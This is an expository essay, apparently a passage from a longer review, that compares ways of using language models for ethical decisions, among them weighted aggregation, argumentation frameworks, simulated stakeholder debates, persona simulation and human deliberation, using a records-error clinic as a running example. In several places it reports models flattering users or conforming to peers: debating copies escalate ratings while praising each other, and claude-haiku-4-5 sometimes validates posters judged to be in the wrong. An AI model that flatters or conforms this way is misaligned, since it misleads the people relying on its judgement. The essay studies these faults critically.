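Some of the low scores come from neutral answers. When Yuan and colleagues counted a score of exactly 0.5 as acceptable, GPT-3.5's agreement on deontology rose from 56 to 78 and Llama's from 38 to 57. Each model also has only one pair of curves for all five theories, so Llama's opinion carries as much weight on deontology, where it agreed least, as on justice.

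The method handles pure noise well. Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under plain averaging, the fake model agreed with the result more closely than any real model did, because its extreme answers moved the average more than the real models' answers, which were mostly near the middle. With the learned weights, the real models' agreement scores changed by less than a tenth of a point. A median might also have worked, but they compared their method only with averaging. Random noise is also the easiest fault to detect. If three models share a mistake and a fourth avoids it, the method will give more weight to the three.

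Yuan and colleagues then retrained how Llama represents the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism" to bring its answers closer to the consensus. Its agreement with the consensus rose by 21 points on deontology and 8 on utilitarianism. In a group of four Llama models, which agreed much less with one another, the same retraining lowered the retrained model's agreement. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method does not create a consensus where there is none. But it still returned a label for every dilemma when applied to that group, and a user who saw only the labels would not know how weak the agreement was.

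### Is the consensus right?

Yuan and colleagues aim for "coherence over correctness" because, they argue, moral dilemmas of this kind seldom have an objectively correct answer. That position is defensible, but it makes "reliability" an awkward name for a model's weights. When several doctors read the same X-ray, the same kind of statistics can estimate who errs most, because the bone is either broken or not. If there is no fact about whether a man should have traded his nephews' games console for furniture, the method can measure only how typical each model is.

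If there is a correct moral judgement, agreement among the models is evidence of it only to the extent that their errors are independent. The formula multiplies the models' curves as though their errors were independent. GPT-4o-mini agreed most closely with the consensus overall, but it also helped form that consensus and wrote the summaries that every model read, so its closer agreement may partly reflect its own influence.

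The evidence from outside the models is modest. For 400 cases, Yuan and colleagues compared the combined labels of four models with the judgements of people recruited online. The labels matched 56% of the time on deontology and 61% on utilitarianism. Guessing between two labels would match about half the time. In cases that people considered totally moral or totally immoral, the matches rose to 68% and 78%. The participants weren't experts in either theory, so some of the mismatches may be their mistakes.

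In the games console case, groups of annotators from Asia and from Europe both found the trade acceptable, but the models did not. Yuan and colleagues say that such disagreements can offer "valuable alternative perspectives". This may be true, but if agreement with people supports the method and disagreement counts as a fresh perspective, no result of the comparison can count against the method.

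In the clinic example, learned weights would give more influence to experts who usually agree with the rest. A simulated patient advocate who regularly asks for wider disclosure than her colleagues would lose influence, whether she is careless or sees something they keep missing. The method would also give the manager a separate probability for each theory. If the letter scored high on justice and low on utilitarianism, the manager would still need a rule for combining the two.

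## Fourth view: the parties should argue until they agree

Aggregation rules treat opinions and scores as fixed. Supporters of the fourth view object that this ignores the reasons behind them. At the clinic, the clerk scored "tell everyone" at 2 out of 10. Perhaps the clerk expects the letter to name whoever carried out the transfer. If so, the manager can leave the name out and describe the error as a software fault, and the clerk may no longer object. An aggregation rule could not have produced that letter, because it only selects from options that someone has already entered.

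Reasons can also defeat a position outright. Suppose three of four participants favour silence because the clinic's check found no harm, and the fourth points out that the check could not cover patients who had left. If their opinions are fixed, silence wins by three votes to one, but in an argument the three should answer the objection or change their minds.

On this view, a model should speak for each party, the parties should exchange reasons, and a moderator should revise the proposal until everyone can accept it.

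### Stakeholders as sources of arguments

In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) worked out how arguments could decide a case without a vote. Their design dates from 2018, and they later called it the Jiminy Advisor, after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. It gives an autonomous system one software agent for each stakeholder. Each agent contributes "if this, then that" norms, and each norm promotes certain values. If the stakeholders all agree that one of the available actions is ethical, the system takes it. Otherwise, the system builds arguments from the norms and its observations, and looks for a set of arguments that can be accepted together.

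Their example is a smart home whose sensors detect a teenager smoking marijuana in a place where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The case produces five arguments:

| Argument | Source | Claim | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Don't alert the police, because it is enough to tell the parents | B |
| B | The law | Alert the police, because a minor who smokes marijuana breaks the law | A and C |
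| C | Manufacturer | Don't alert the police, because the house should protect its customers' privacy | B |
| D | Teenager | Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal | B |
| E | Sensors | The smoking is recreational | D |

A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. It defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set that cannot grow any further is a preferred extension. These definitions settle part of the case:

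1. Nothing attacks E, so it stands.
2. E attacks D, and nothing attacks E in return, so D falls.
3. B still has two attackers, A and C. It attacks both of them, so it can defend itself.
4. A and C can each defend themselves against B in the same way, and they don't attack each other.

This leaves two preferred extensions. The house calls the police under the one containing B and E, but not under the one containing A, C and E.

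The method works best when a fact changes. If the sensors had shown that the smoking was medical, E would disappear and nothing would attack D. D would then defeat B, and the only preferred extension would be A, C and D. The house would not call the police, regardless of how many stakeholders wanted it to.

With recreational smoking, however, the arguments alone don't determine which of the two extensions to accept. Liao and colleagues therefore rank the values that the arguments promote, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers, and health. They offer two ways to compare sets of values. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. When all the values are in a single ranking, this amounts to comparing the highest value in each set.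 The police win because B promotes legality, however many lower values the other side promotes. The "elitist" principle amounts to comparing the lowest value in each set. Both sets include health, the lowest-ranked value, so they tie.

The system can explain that it chose B because E defeats D, and B itself defeats its other attackers, A and C. This explanation is weaker than it looks, because the parents could defend A in the same way by saying that A defeats B. The choice depends on the ranking of values, so the method still needs an aggregation rule. Liao and colleagues say that certification authorities might supply the ranking, or the user if the system is not safety-critical, and that the stakeholders may need another layer of argument to agree on it. They also warn that a stakeholder who writes its norms after reading everyone else's could gain an unfair advantage.

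The design also assumes that the agents can produce new arguments for each case. Liao and colleagues regarded this as a largely unsolved problem in 2019, but language models have since made it easy.

### A simulated public

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Jan Leike (2023) suggested using language models to simulate public deliberation. Leike, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, presented this as a personal idea, not company policy. He argued that AI systems already face questions of value, such as whether to refuse to tell a racist joke or what to say when someone asks about abortion, and that they may later help decide which research to pursue or which drugs are safe enough to approve. His subtitle refers to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. Leike said he wanted something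 more modest that developers could build in the medium term and that would greatly improve on the current situation.

Unlike a council of stakeholders, a simulated public consists mostly of people with nothing at stake. It could set the clinic's policy on records errors before anyone knew whose file was wrong or which clerk had made the transfer, so its members would have less reason to favour their own side. But they would also know less about living with a wrong allergy note.

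*Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal trial of a related idea. A GPT model debated a constitution (a list of principles for an AI system to follow) on behalf of various demographic groups. The post reports that the model did little beyond "a union of ideas" and expresses hope that more rounds of debate would help. A document that includes every group's request may be acceptable to all of them, but it provides no way to resolve conflicts between requests.

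Another objection is that language models cannot, even in principle, serve some of the functions of democracy. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) opposes handing them formal democratic decisions for this reason. It identifies six values that democratic institutions serve, some of which matter apart from the quality of the decisions. For example, a simulated public might reach the same decision as a real one, but nobody would have had a say in it. The objection is weaker when a clinic manager only wants advice, or when a model helps real people deliberate, a use that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* discusses.

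### Five rounds and a vote

Cooper and Velásquez extended Narration-of-Thought, their five-section prompt for a single model, into a discussion between three agents. One speaks for the person who formally decides, one for the party most affected, and one for a third party. A separate model, the moderator, drafts proposals meant to satisfy them. The protocol has five rounds, which they number from zero:

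- Round 0: each agent writes a five-section statement from its own position.
- Round 1: the agents reply to one another.
- Round 2: each agent states its final position, and the moderator writes a draft based on all three.
- Round 3: each agent accepts the draft, accepts it with changes, or rejects it.
- Round 4: the moderator writes a second draft that addresses all the requested changes, and each agent accepts or rejects it.

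If every contribution takes one call to a model, this comes to 17 calls, compared with one for the single-model version.

At the clinic, the three agents could be the manager, a former patient whose file may have been wrong, and the clerk. The first draft might propose a letter to the affected patients. The former patient asks the clinic to trace people who have moved, the clerk asks to add that the software caused the error, and the manager asks to send the letters in batches so that the phone lines aren't overloaded. These requests are compatible, so the second draft can include them all. The protocol handles cases like this best, and this one would be harder if the former patient wanted to know who had made the mistake.

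Cooper and Velásquez compared four designs on five scenarios they wrote to produce conflict, including one about hospital allocation and one about a whistleblower at a drug company. They planned 100 debates, half with gpt-5.4-nano and half with the older gpt-4o. A third OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, moderated.

| Design | What the agents do at the end | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Choose an action from a fixed list | 6% |
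| Open choice | Choose an action or propose a new one | 9% |
| Draft | Accept the moderator's draft, accept it with changes, or reject it | 0% |
| Revised draft | Accept or reject the moderator's second draft | 95.1% |

When the agents could propose new actions, they did so in 73% of their final statements, and the moderator could form a coherent compromise in 82% of the debates. But the agents rarely converged on that compromise on their own. When the moderator showed them a draft of it, none rejected it, but each wanted a different change. The second draft addressed 2.98 of the three requests on average, and the agents accepted it in 242 of 246 votes.

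The four rejections came from four different debates, all with gpt-5.4-nano. They occurred in the whistleblower scenario, where the affected role was a senior colleague, and in a scenario about an engineer of self-driving cars, where it was a future pedestrian. Cooper and Velásquez say that the drafts directly undermined what these parties had at stake, and that a working system should refer such rejections to a person. The agent for the formal decider never rejected a second draft. With so few rejections this may be chance, but it could also happen if the drafts favoured the formal decider.

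### How many debates ended in agreement?

The 95.1% consensus rate is 78 out of 82 debates. It leaves out 18 of the 100 planned debates, which never reached a vote because the moderator found nothing to propose as a first draft. Including them lowers the rate to 78%, still far above 6%, but the omitted debates probably include some of the hardest.

Ten debates were planned for gpt-5.4-nano in the hospital scenario. Six dropped out before a vote, and the other four ended in consensus. The consensus rate is therefore 100% of the debates that reached a vote, but 40% of those planned.

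Cooper and Velásquez also repeated the later rounds of the gpt-5.4-nano debates with claude-sonnet-4-6, an Anthropic model, as the moderator. All 50 debates reached a vote this time, and 44 (88%) ended in consensus. They compare this with 90% under the original moderator (36 of the 40 debates that reached a vote) and conclude that the choice of moderator makes no detectable difference. But those 36 are only 72% of the 50 planned debates, so the new moderator may have done better, although the gap could still be chance. With the new moderator, all ten hospital debates ended in consensus, while only six of the ten about the self-driving car did, compared with nine under the original moderator.

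They then ran 60 debates on 30 everyday dilemmas, using gpt-5.4-nano and claude-sonnet-4-6 as the agents. In 22 debates, the three agents agreed before any draft was needed. The other 38 went to a vote, and 35 of those votes were unanimous. All three agents therefore agreed in 57 of the 60 debates, or 95%, but Cooper and Velásquez report 100% "combined convergence", a term they don't define, with no rejected proposals. The figure must include the three debates that ended without full consensus. They may mean that at least two of the three agents accepted every draft, which is how they define partial convergence elsewhere.

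An appendix reports a less favourable result on another 30 dilemmas, again with two models as agents and with claude-sonnet-4-6 as the moderator. Only 52% of the debates using the five-section statements ended in full consensus, compared with 63% when the agents were simply told to think step by step as they wrote their statements. The difference is within the margin of error, but the result gives no reason to think that the five-section statements produced the agreement. Cooper and Velásquez acknowledge this result and claim only that their prompt did better than an automatically optimised step-by-step prompt, which reached 32%.

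The four designs also measure different things. In the first two, three agents apparently had to arrive at the same action unaided. In the last, they only had to approve a single text. Part of the rise from 0% to 95.1% may come from removing the middle answer. An agent that liked the first draft but wanted one more change could say so, but it could only accept or reject the second draft. A yes-or-no vote on the first draft would show how much the revision contributed, but Cooper and Velásquez don't report one.

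They interpret acceptance as a sign that the agents revise their positions once the moderator has met their objections. It could equally be a sign that models tend to agree. One test would be to have the moderator present a "revised" draft that ignores one party's request. If that party accepted it about as often as a real revision, we would learn little about the proposal from the vote.

### Unanimity or majority?

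In the third design, the moderator had to revise the first draft because the voting rule required unanimity. No debate reached full consensus on that draft, but at least two thirds of the agents agreed in every debate. If a majority had been enough, the discussion would have ended there, without anyone having to address the remaining requests.

Unanimity also protects a party whose interests the others are willing to ignore. The former patient who would lose a vote to three simulated experts can refuse to agree until the proposal takes her interests into account. This argument is stronger for interests than for opinions, since nobody needs to bargain with an expert who is wrong.

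But a party with a veto can also use it to keep things as they are. If the clinic sends no letter until everyone agrees, anyone who prefers silence only has to keep refusing. The clerk, who scored silence at 10, would then have more power than the patients. The manager could instead announce that she will write to everyone if they don't agree, which would give the clerk a reason to compromise. The three parties could end up with different letters depending on which default she chose. The paper mentions no consequence for Cooper and Velásquez's agents if the talks failed, so they did not face this problem.

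Parties left out of the debate have no veto. In the clinic debate, nobody speaks for the patients with correct files. The manager, the former patient and the clerk might agree to close the appointments line for two weeks to handle calls about the error, because none of them would be harmed by the closure. Including more parties would help, but each one adds requests that the moderator has to reconcile. Cooper and Velásquez themselves caution that agreement between simulated stakeholders does not mean that real ones consent.

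### What discussion does to a judgement

Discussion might also change the parties' moral views, and not necessarily through better arguments. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and five open models (Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ). Each model judged moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself.

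In the solo condition, the model wrote a private argument and rated how acceptable an action was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, the copies talked for six rounds with instructions to reach a consensus. They gave a rating in every round and a private rating at the end. The dilemmas came from research on human moral judgement. In personal dilemmas, someone directly harms a person to benefit others, for instance by pushing one person to their death to save five. In impersonal dilemmas, the harm is less direct, as when someone flips a switch.

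Groups rated the harmful action as more acceptable than solo models did, a shift known as the utilitarian boost. Keshmirian and colleagues estimated it with a regression for ordered ratings. Leaving out the terms for differences between dilemmas, it has this form:

log odds of a rating of k or lower = κₖ − β × Group

Here κₖ is a baseline for each point k on the scale, and Group is 1 for groups and 0 for solo models. A positive β means groups gave higher ratings. For personal dilemmas β was 0.594, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. If a solo model rated an action 5 or higher 30% of the time, a group would do so about 44% of the time. Ratings for impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

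All six models showed the boost in personal dilemmas. It was largest for Gemma 3 (1.65) and Qwen3 (1.23) and smallest for GPT-4.1 (0.57), for which it was significant only in groups of three. Groups of two and three did not differ significantly overall. The models' solo averages on these dilemmas ranged from 2.66 to 3.56, below the neutral point of 4, so a higher rating did not necessarily mean approval.

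The results were less uniform on a separate set of dilemmas that compared harmful actions with harmful omissions. In groups, Qwen3 and QwQ became more accepting of harmful actions, but Qwen2.5 became less accepting of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting of harmful omissions.

Human groups also become more utilitarian. Marta Rokosz and colleagues attributed this to greater sensitivity to consequences, with no change in people's respect for moral rules. Keshmirian and colleagues argue that the causes differ in models, and that some become more willing to break rules in groups while others become more impartial. Their evidence is hard to interpret. They report in the text that, across all models, groups scored higher on impartial concern for everyone's welfare. But in their table of results by model, five of the six estimates for impartiality are negative, and five of the six for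 willingness to cause harm are positive. Taken at face value, the table suggests that groups mostly became less impartial and more tolerant of harm.

On a questionnaire designed to separate consequences from rules, the only significant shift across all models was in cases where the beneficial action broke no rule. This resembles the human pattern, but individual models differed from it. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best consequences, and Llama groups also became more favourable to some decisions with worse outcomes. The causes seem to vary between models, but it isn't clear what they are.

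A utilitarian shift may be an improvement if the solo models were too reluctant to endorse harm for a greater benefit. But identical copies add no new facts, professional training or interests to the discussion, so they can learn little from each other that one copy could not have worked out alone. The shift may simply come from longer reasoning, and the study cannot rule this out because it did not test a single model reasoning alone for six rounds.

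One published transcript makes mutual encouragement look like part of the explanation. Two agents discuss a parent in wartime who must hand over one child to be killed or lose both. Here are their ratings:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | In private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The second agent introduces the idea of "moral resilience" in the second round, and from then on both repeat it while praising each other's insights. Very little else is new, but the ratings keep rising. A good argument would justify a higher rating once, but these agents seem to raise theirs again each time they hear the same argument. This is a single example, but automated analysis of all the arguments suggests a similar pattern. One classifier labelled 12% of solo arguments as expressing approval,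 compared with 33% of group arguments.

Keshmirian and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on conformity. Zhiyuan Weng and colleagues found that models tend to shift their answers towards those of their peers, and Angana Borah and colleagues found that shared beliefs in groups of models can amplify bias. The overly agreeable personas in Seo and colleagues' classroom trial fit this pattern, and ADEPT's changed votes might too, unless they changed by chance.

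Discussion may also make a model more indulgent towards the user. Cooper and Velásquez's small test of flattery included some posts by people whom other forum users had judged to be in the wrong. With the single-model version of Narration-of-Thought, claude-haiku-4-5 never offered these people emotional validation, but with the multi-agent version it sometimes did. With only ten posts, this is weak evidence.

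None of these experiments matches the clinic debate exactly. Keshmirian and colleagues' agents had no assigned interests, and an agent representing a former patient, with a clear stake, might hold out longer than they did. The clinic's choices are also much milder than killing one person to save five. The most likely danger is a proposal that sacrifices one party for the others' comfort. For instance, the agents might persuade each other to name the clerk in the letter because a named culprit would reassure several thousand patients.

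### Private votes and recorded dissent

Supporters of the fourth view can reply that conformity is a long-known problem in human institutions, which have ways to limit it. Members can vote privately at the end, so that nobody has to defy the group openly, and the report can record who disagreed and why.

A private vote helps people because someone can stay quiet through a meeting and still disagree. This probably doesn't work for a language model, because an agent votes after reading the whole discussion, including its own earlier concessions. Telling the agent that nobody will see its vote removes the audience, but the agent still reads the text that changed its answer. In the wartime transcript, the first agent's private rating was even higher than its last public one. Keshmirian and colleagues collected private ratings after every discussion but don't report how they compared with the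 public ones, so it is unknown whether privacy usually makes a difference.

Hiding the discussion from the voter might work better. The system could start a fresh copy of the former patient's agent, give it only her original concerns and the final draft, and ask whether the draft is acceptable. If the fresh copy rejects what the agent in the debate accepted, either the debate contained a good reason to accept the draft or the agent gave in without one. The manager could read the part of the discussion where the agent changed its position and judge which happened. The system could also collect a rating from each agent before the discussion starts, as the nominal group technique does with written ideas, to give the manager another point of comparison.

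Recording dissent is easy and clearly worth doing, but it only captures dissent that remains at the vote. In Cooper and Velásquez's main experiment, no agent rejected the first draft and 1.6% of the votes rejected the second, so there was very little dissent to record. The final positions from Round 2 would probably be more informative. For example, if the former patient's agent had asked for a phone call and then accepted a letter, the manager should see both the request and the acceptance.

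A developer could also give one agent the job of objecting. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that future work test dissenting voices as a remedy. To test this, a developer could include some plainly unacceptable proposals, such as a letter that blames the clerk by name for a software fault, and compare how often the group agrees to them with and without the dissenter.

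## Fifth view: real people must be asked

Suppose the clinic debate ends well, with the former patient's agent asking for a phone call, settling for a letter and voting yes. The former patient herself has agreed to nothing and doesn't know that the debate took place. If the letter upsets her, the manager can hardly reply that she accepted it. People who hold the fifth view think that a better simulation would not change this. Someone who correctly predicts that a neighbour would lend his ladder still has to ask before taking it. In the debates run by Cooper and Velásquez, models cast all the votes, so the agents' nearly constant agreement did not show that any real person had agreed.

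A real patient can also give the clinic information that no model could have. She may have had a rash last spring that nobody connected with her medicine, or she may have already found the wrong note and asked her new doctor to delete it. If the clinic handles the error badly, she can complain and make it reconsider. A simulated patient can draw only on the prompt and the training data, and can't object after the program stops.

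The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas built a theory of ethics, called discourse ethics, around this requirement. It holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a practical discourse, a discussion in which anyone may question any claim and the outcome depends only on which argument is better. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he insisted that people actually hold the discussion, and that one person cannot replace it by imagining every side. He argued that taking part is a person's best protection against others who distort her interests. The others can still challenge her own account of those interests, and she may come to see them differently.

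The objection about permission holds even if a model predicts perfectly what people would agree to. The word "could" might still seem to allow simulation, because if a policy on letters is valid when all the patients could agree to it, a model might try to predict whether they would. The natural reply is that people change their minds in discussion for reasons outsiders cannot foresee, but better models would weaken that reply.

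How much permission matters depends on the decision. The manager can send a letter without anyone's consent, and a patient who would rather not receive one has a claim to be heard but can't veto it. If the clinic wanted to pass her file to an outside auditor, however, it might need her agreement, and simulated agreement would not count.

### How personas misrepresent groups

Simulated stakeholders may also be poor predictors of what real people would say. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, give two reasons to expect this. First, text on the internet rarely records who wrote it. A passage that mentions a blind person may well come from a sighted writer, so a model told to speak as a blind person may reproduce what sighted people think about blind people. Second, training rewards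 a model for the most likely continuation, which favours a group's typical answer over the range of answers its members would give.

Wang and colleagues tested both ideas with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity. They collected 100 free-text answers for each group from each source and used six measures of similarity to see whether a model's answers were closer to the group's own or to the outsiders' imitations.

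Testing four models on six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question of what it is like to be such a person in America today. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and only 15 for White people. The pattern disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

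The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers to each question into five categories, and 100 answers from either GPT model tended to fall into only three. The answers the models gave as non-binary people often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants gave more complicated accounts, and one participant used both "he" and "they".

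Two remedies helped a little. Giving the persona a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, but using names helped less for White personas. Raising the temperature made GPT-4's answers more varied, but they turned into nonsense before they became as varied as people's answers on any measure of meaning.

These figures measure resemblance, and an outsider's imitation can still be right about what someone wants. Several of the political results are only just over half. For the clinic, the mechanism is more worrying than any single number, because doctors, managers and lawyers wrote much of the text about patients that models are trained on. A simulated patient may therefore sound like a doctor's idea of one. Wang and colleagues tested demographic identities, not roles such as patient.

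Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models, but later studies have found related faults. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that five models described non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas in less varied terms than others. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models on personality, moral reasoning and self-introductions, and in all of them personas with different profiles tended to give similar answers. Further training meant to improve the personas made this worse in both cases examined. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that in Bangladesh, people's own responses scored higher than the models' for every kind of persona.

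The errors extend to moral values. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 countries with survey answers from more than 90,000 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and least accurate for the Middle East. An earlier account of the work, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, found that GPT models overestimated how much people value care and underestimated how much they value purity. A simulated patient could similarly misjudge how a family would feel about a stranger reading its medical notes.

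Longer descriptions do not reliably make personas more distinct. They did in Seo and colleagues' classroom system, but *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that added detail often made personas more alike and less accurate. In its marketing tasks, personas defined only by age and gender predicted behaviour better than elaborate customer profiles. Other research has improved predictions by giving models much more personal context about real individuals. The results may differ because a real interview contains information about someone, whereas an invented biography gives the model more to stereotype.

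Even with good group averages, the manager would not know what a particular patient wants. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study of "digital twins", models that answer as particular people. The twins varied less than the people did on 154 of 164 outcomes. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they imitated was about 0.2 at best, which accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. Because consent must come from each individual, the low correlation is the more damaging of the two results.

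### The Habermas Machine

A model can also help real people to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues describe a mediator that they named the Habermas Machine. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a social or political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse.
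3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.
4. The members read the winning statement and write critiques of it.
5. The system drafts new statements in the light of the critiques and selects again.
6. The members judge the revised statement.

The experiments involved 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in about 56% of direct comparisons, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after only reading one another's opinions. The statements also gave prominent space to dissenting views and did not just restate the majority's.

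A preference of 56% is a small advantage, but an AI mediator that does even slightly better than a person can also serve far more groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute counts this scalability among the main attractions of these systems.

The drafting and revising closely resemble Cooper and Velásquez's debate, and the third step contains a simulated vote. But in the Habermas Machine, people write the critiques. If the second model misjudges what a member will accept, that member can object in the next step, and the system has to respond.

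Despite its name, the machine doesn't produce the kind of discussion Habermas had in mind, because the members write to a mediator and never question one another directly. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. That seems right for a community that has to live with its decision, but the relational side matters less for a clinic that wants to know what a dozen patients think of a draft letter. A statement that everyone can endorse may also be vague, and endorsing a view on public policy is easier than accepting a personal loss.

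### The Brussels citizen jury

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) reports on a slower method, the citizen jury, in which residents chosen partly by lot learn about a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. The paper's jury, held in Brussels, considered an AI system that would decide which households receive electricity during a brownout, when there is too little for everyone.

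Online and street campaigns recruited 100 volunteers, and a sortition algorithm selected 20 of them. Only 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the third, although the organisers paid them and held the sessions at weekends. Each session lasted eight hours. The jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, and wrote short utopian or dystopian stories about the system. They also had to choose which of two fictional households should have priority, which led to an emotional argument about solidarity, vulnerability and equity.

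They ended with seven principles. The system must meet everyone's primary needs, favour the disadvantaged, and never cut off a household without checking its situation. It must also exclude data that could lead to discrimination, collect as little data as possible, let people audit its algorithms in ordinary language, and take users' objections into account.

The jury did not change a real system, because there was no dataset, model or plan for deployment. The researchers therefore could not answer the jurors' questions about how the system would work, so the jurors wrote principles instead of specific recommendations. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that their list looks much like the ones experts write. They had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether the city should use AI for this purpose at all. One juror called this the main bias in the process.

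Real participation therefore does not guarantee influence. People have a say only on the questions that the organisers leave open. A manager who decided who would get a letter and then invited patients to discuss its wording would repeat the mistake. The nine who stayed may also have differed from the eleven who left. Still, the published article includes the juror's complaint, which counts against the organisers. A model playing a persona might also produce criticism of its prompt, but nobody would be obliged to respond.

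### Parties who cannot be asked

Defenders of simulation reply that some of those affected cannot join any discussion. The clinic's future patients have not registered yet, the cows in Mepham's ethical matrix cannot answer questions, and a patient with advanced dementia may not understand the question. A rule that counted only real participants would leave out many of those least able to protect themselves.

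Institutions already have people speak for such parties. A relative or guardian who decides for a patient without capacity usually knows her, has duties to her, and can lose the role by neglecting those duties. A model has no duties to the patient, but it could help the guardian by listing treatments to ask about or wishes the patient may have expressed before she fell ill.

For animals and future people, the alternative to a simulated voice is mostly another guess, which makes simulation more acceptable but also harder to correct. A farmer can still see whether cows use a softer floor, and next year's patients will be able to say whether the clinic's policy suits them, but nobody can check a persona that speaks for people two centuries from now.

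Another difficulty is that asking people takes time. A model that answers in seconds cannot convene anyone, and the hospitals in ADEPT's test case would have run out of ventilators before a jury met. But organisations can often ask in advance. The clinic could ask its patients today what to do about any future records error, and a model could consult their answer when an error occurs.

Asking people can also reveal what they might prefer not to know. If the manager asks a patient whether she wants to hear about an error in her file, the patient learns that there may be one. The manager could instead ask a patients' group the question hypothetically, or include it on the registration form for new patients. Either would provide evidence from real people, but not the consent of the patients whose files were wrong.

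Emergency medicine is a sensible model for these cases. Doctors assume that an unconscious patient would agree to treatment, because they cannot ask her and waiting would be dangerous. This assumption justifies acting only while she cannot speak for herself, so she can refuse further treatment when she wakes.

### The Empty Chair

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) put simulated voices into a real discussion. Nineteen undergraduates met for three days to recommend ways to make their university more sustainable. They were volunteers, most already cared about sustainability, and no university staff took part. In an earlier assembly, students had struggled to play absent parties convincingly themselves.

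The trial lasted an hour. Four small groups spent the first half drafting questions for a panel of experts while software transcribed their conversation. GPT-4o then used the transcript to generate three fictional people whom the university's decision might affect, at least one of them with little interest in sustainability. Each had a biography, an income and a political leaning. The students chose one, read that person's objections and what the person thought was missing, and discussed whether to take these into account. The tool could also write a question for the experts on the person's behalf.

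The students gave the tool 6.16 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. Several personas were owners of small businesses, and at least two groups later proposed questions about what the university's plans would cost such businesses. The generated questions scored lowest, at 5.42, and the groups rejected most of them. Students found them too general or repetitive. This may be partly because the model was prompted to keep its questions "relatively general".

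The students' average self-reported empathy with people who disagreed with them about sustainability also rose, from 4.84 before the assembly to 5.53 afterwards. The tool may have contributed little to this increase, because the students had also spent the day in other discussions and Fulay and Roy had no control group.

One student warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices if organisers used it instead of inviting diverse people. Fulay and Roy share this concern, and they did not ask any business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them. One persona was a facilities worker, and a student remarked that such workers know more about where waste occurs than the university's president does. Real facilities workers were presumably nearby, and the persona may have been more useful for showing the students whom to ask than for anything it wrote.

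### Rivelli's conditions

In *AIMED*, Rivelli (2025) sets out when using AI in an ethical decision is legitimate, starting from the claim that people must supply the values. Data about what people believe cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do. A learning system also needs built-in assumptions, and in ethics these involve value choices. Finally, applying an abstract norm takes judgement from people in the situation.

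Rivelli then borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who separated the discovery of an idea from its justification. A model may help people discover options, but its output never counts as a reason for choosing one. Five conditions follow:

| Condition | What it requires | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Human normative primacy | Identifiable people supply the decisive values and endorse the final justification | The manager states in her own name that patients should hear about errors in their files unless telling them would do serious harm |
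| Assisted discovery only | AI suggests and drafts options but adds no weight to any of them | The model points out that other hospitals may hold copies of the wrong notes, but nobody defends a letter on the ground that the model recommended it |
| Scrutable proposals | Each proposal is a clear, step-by-step procedure | Phone patients with a recorded severe allergy within two days, write to the others within two weeks, and trace anyone whose letter comes back |
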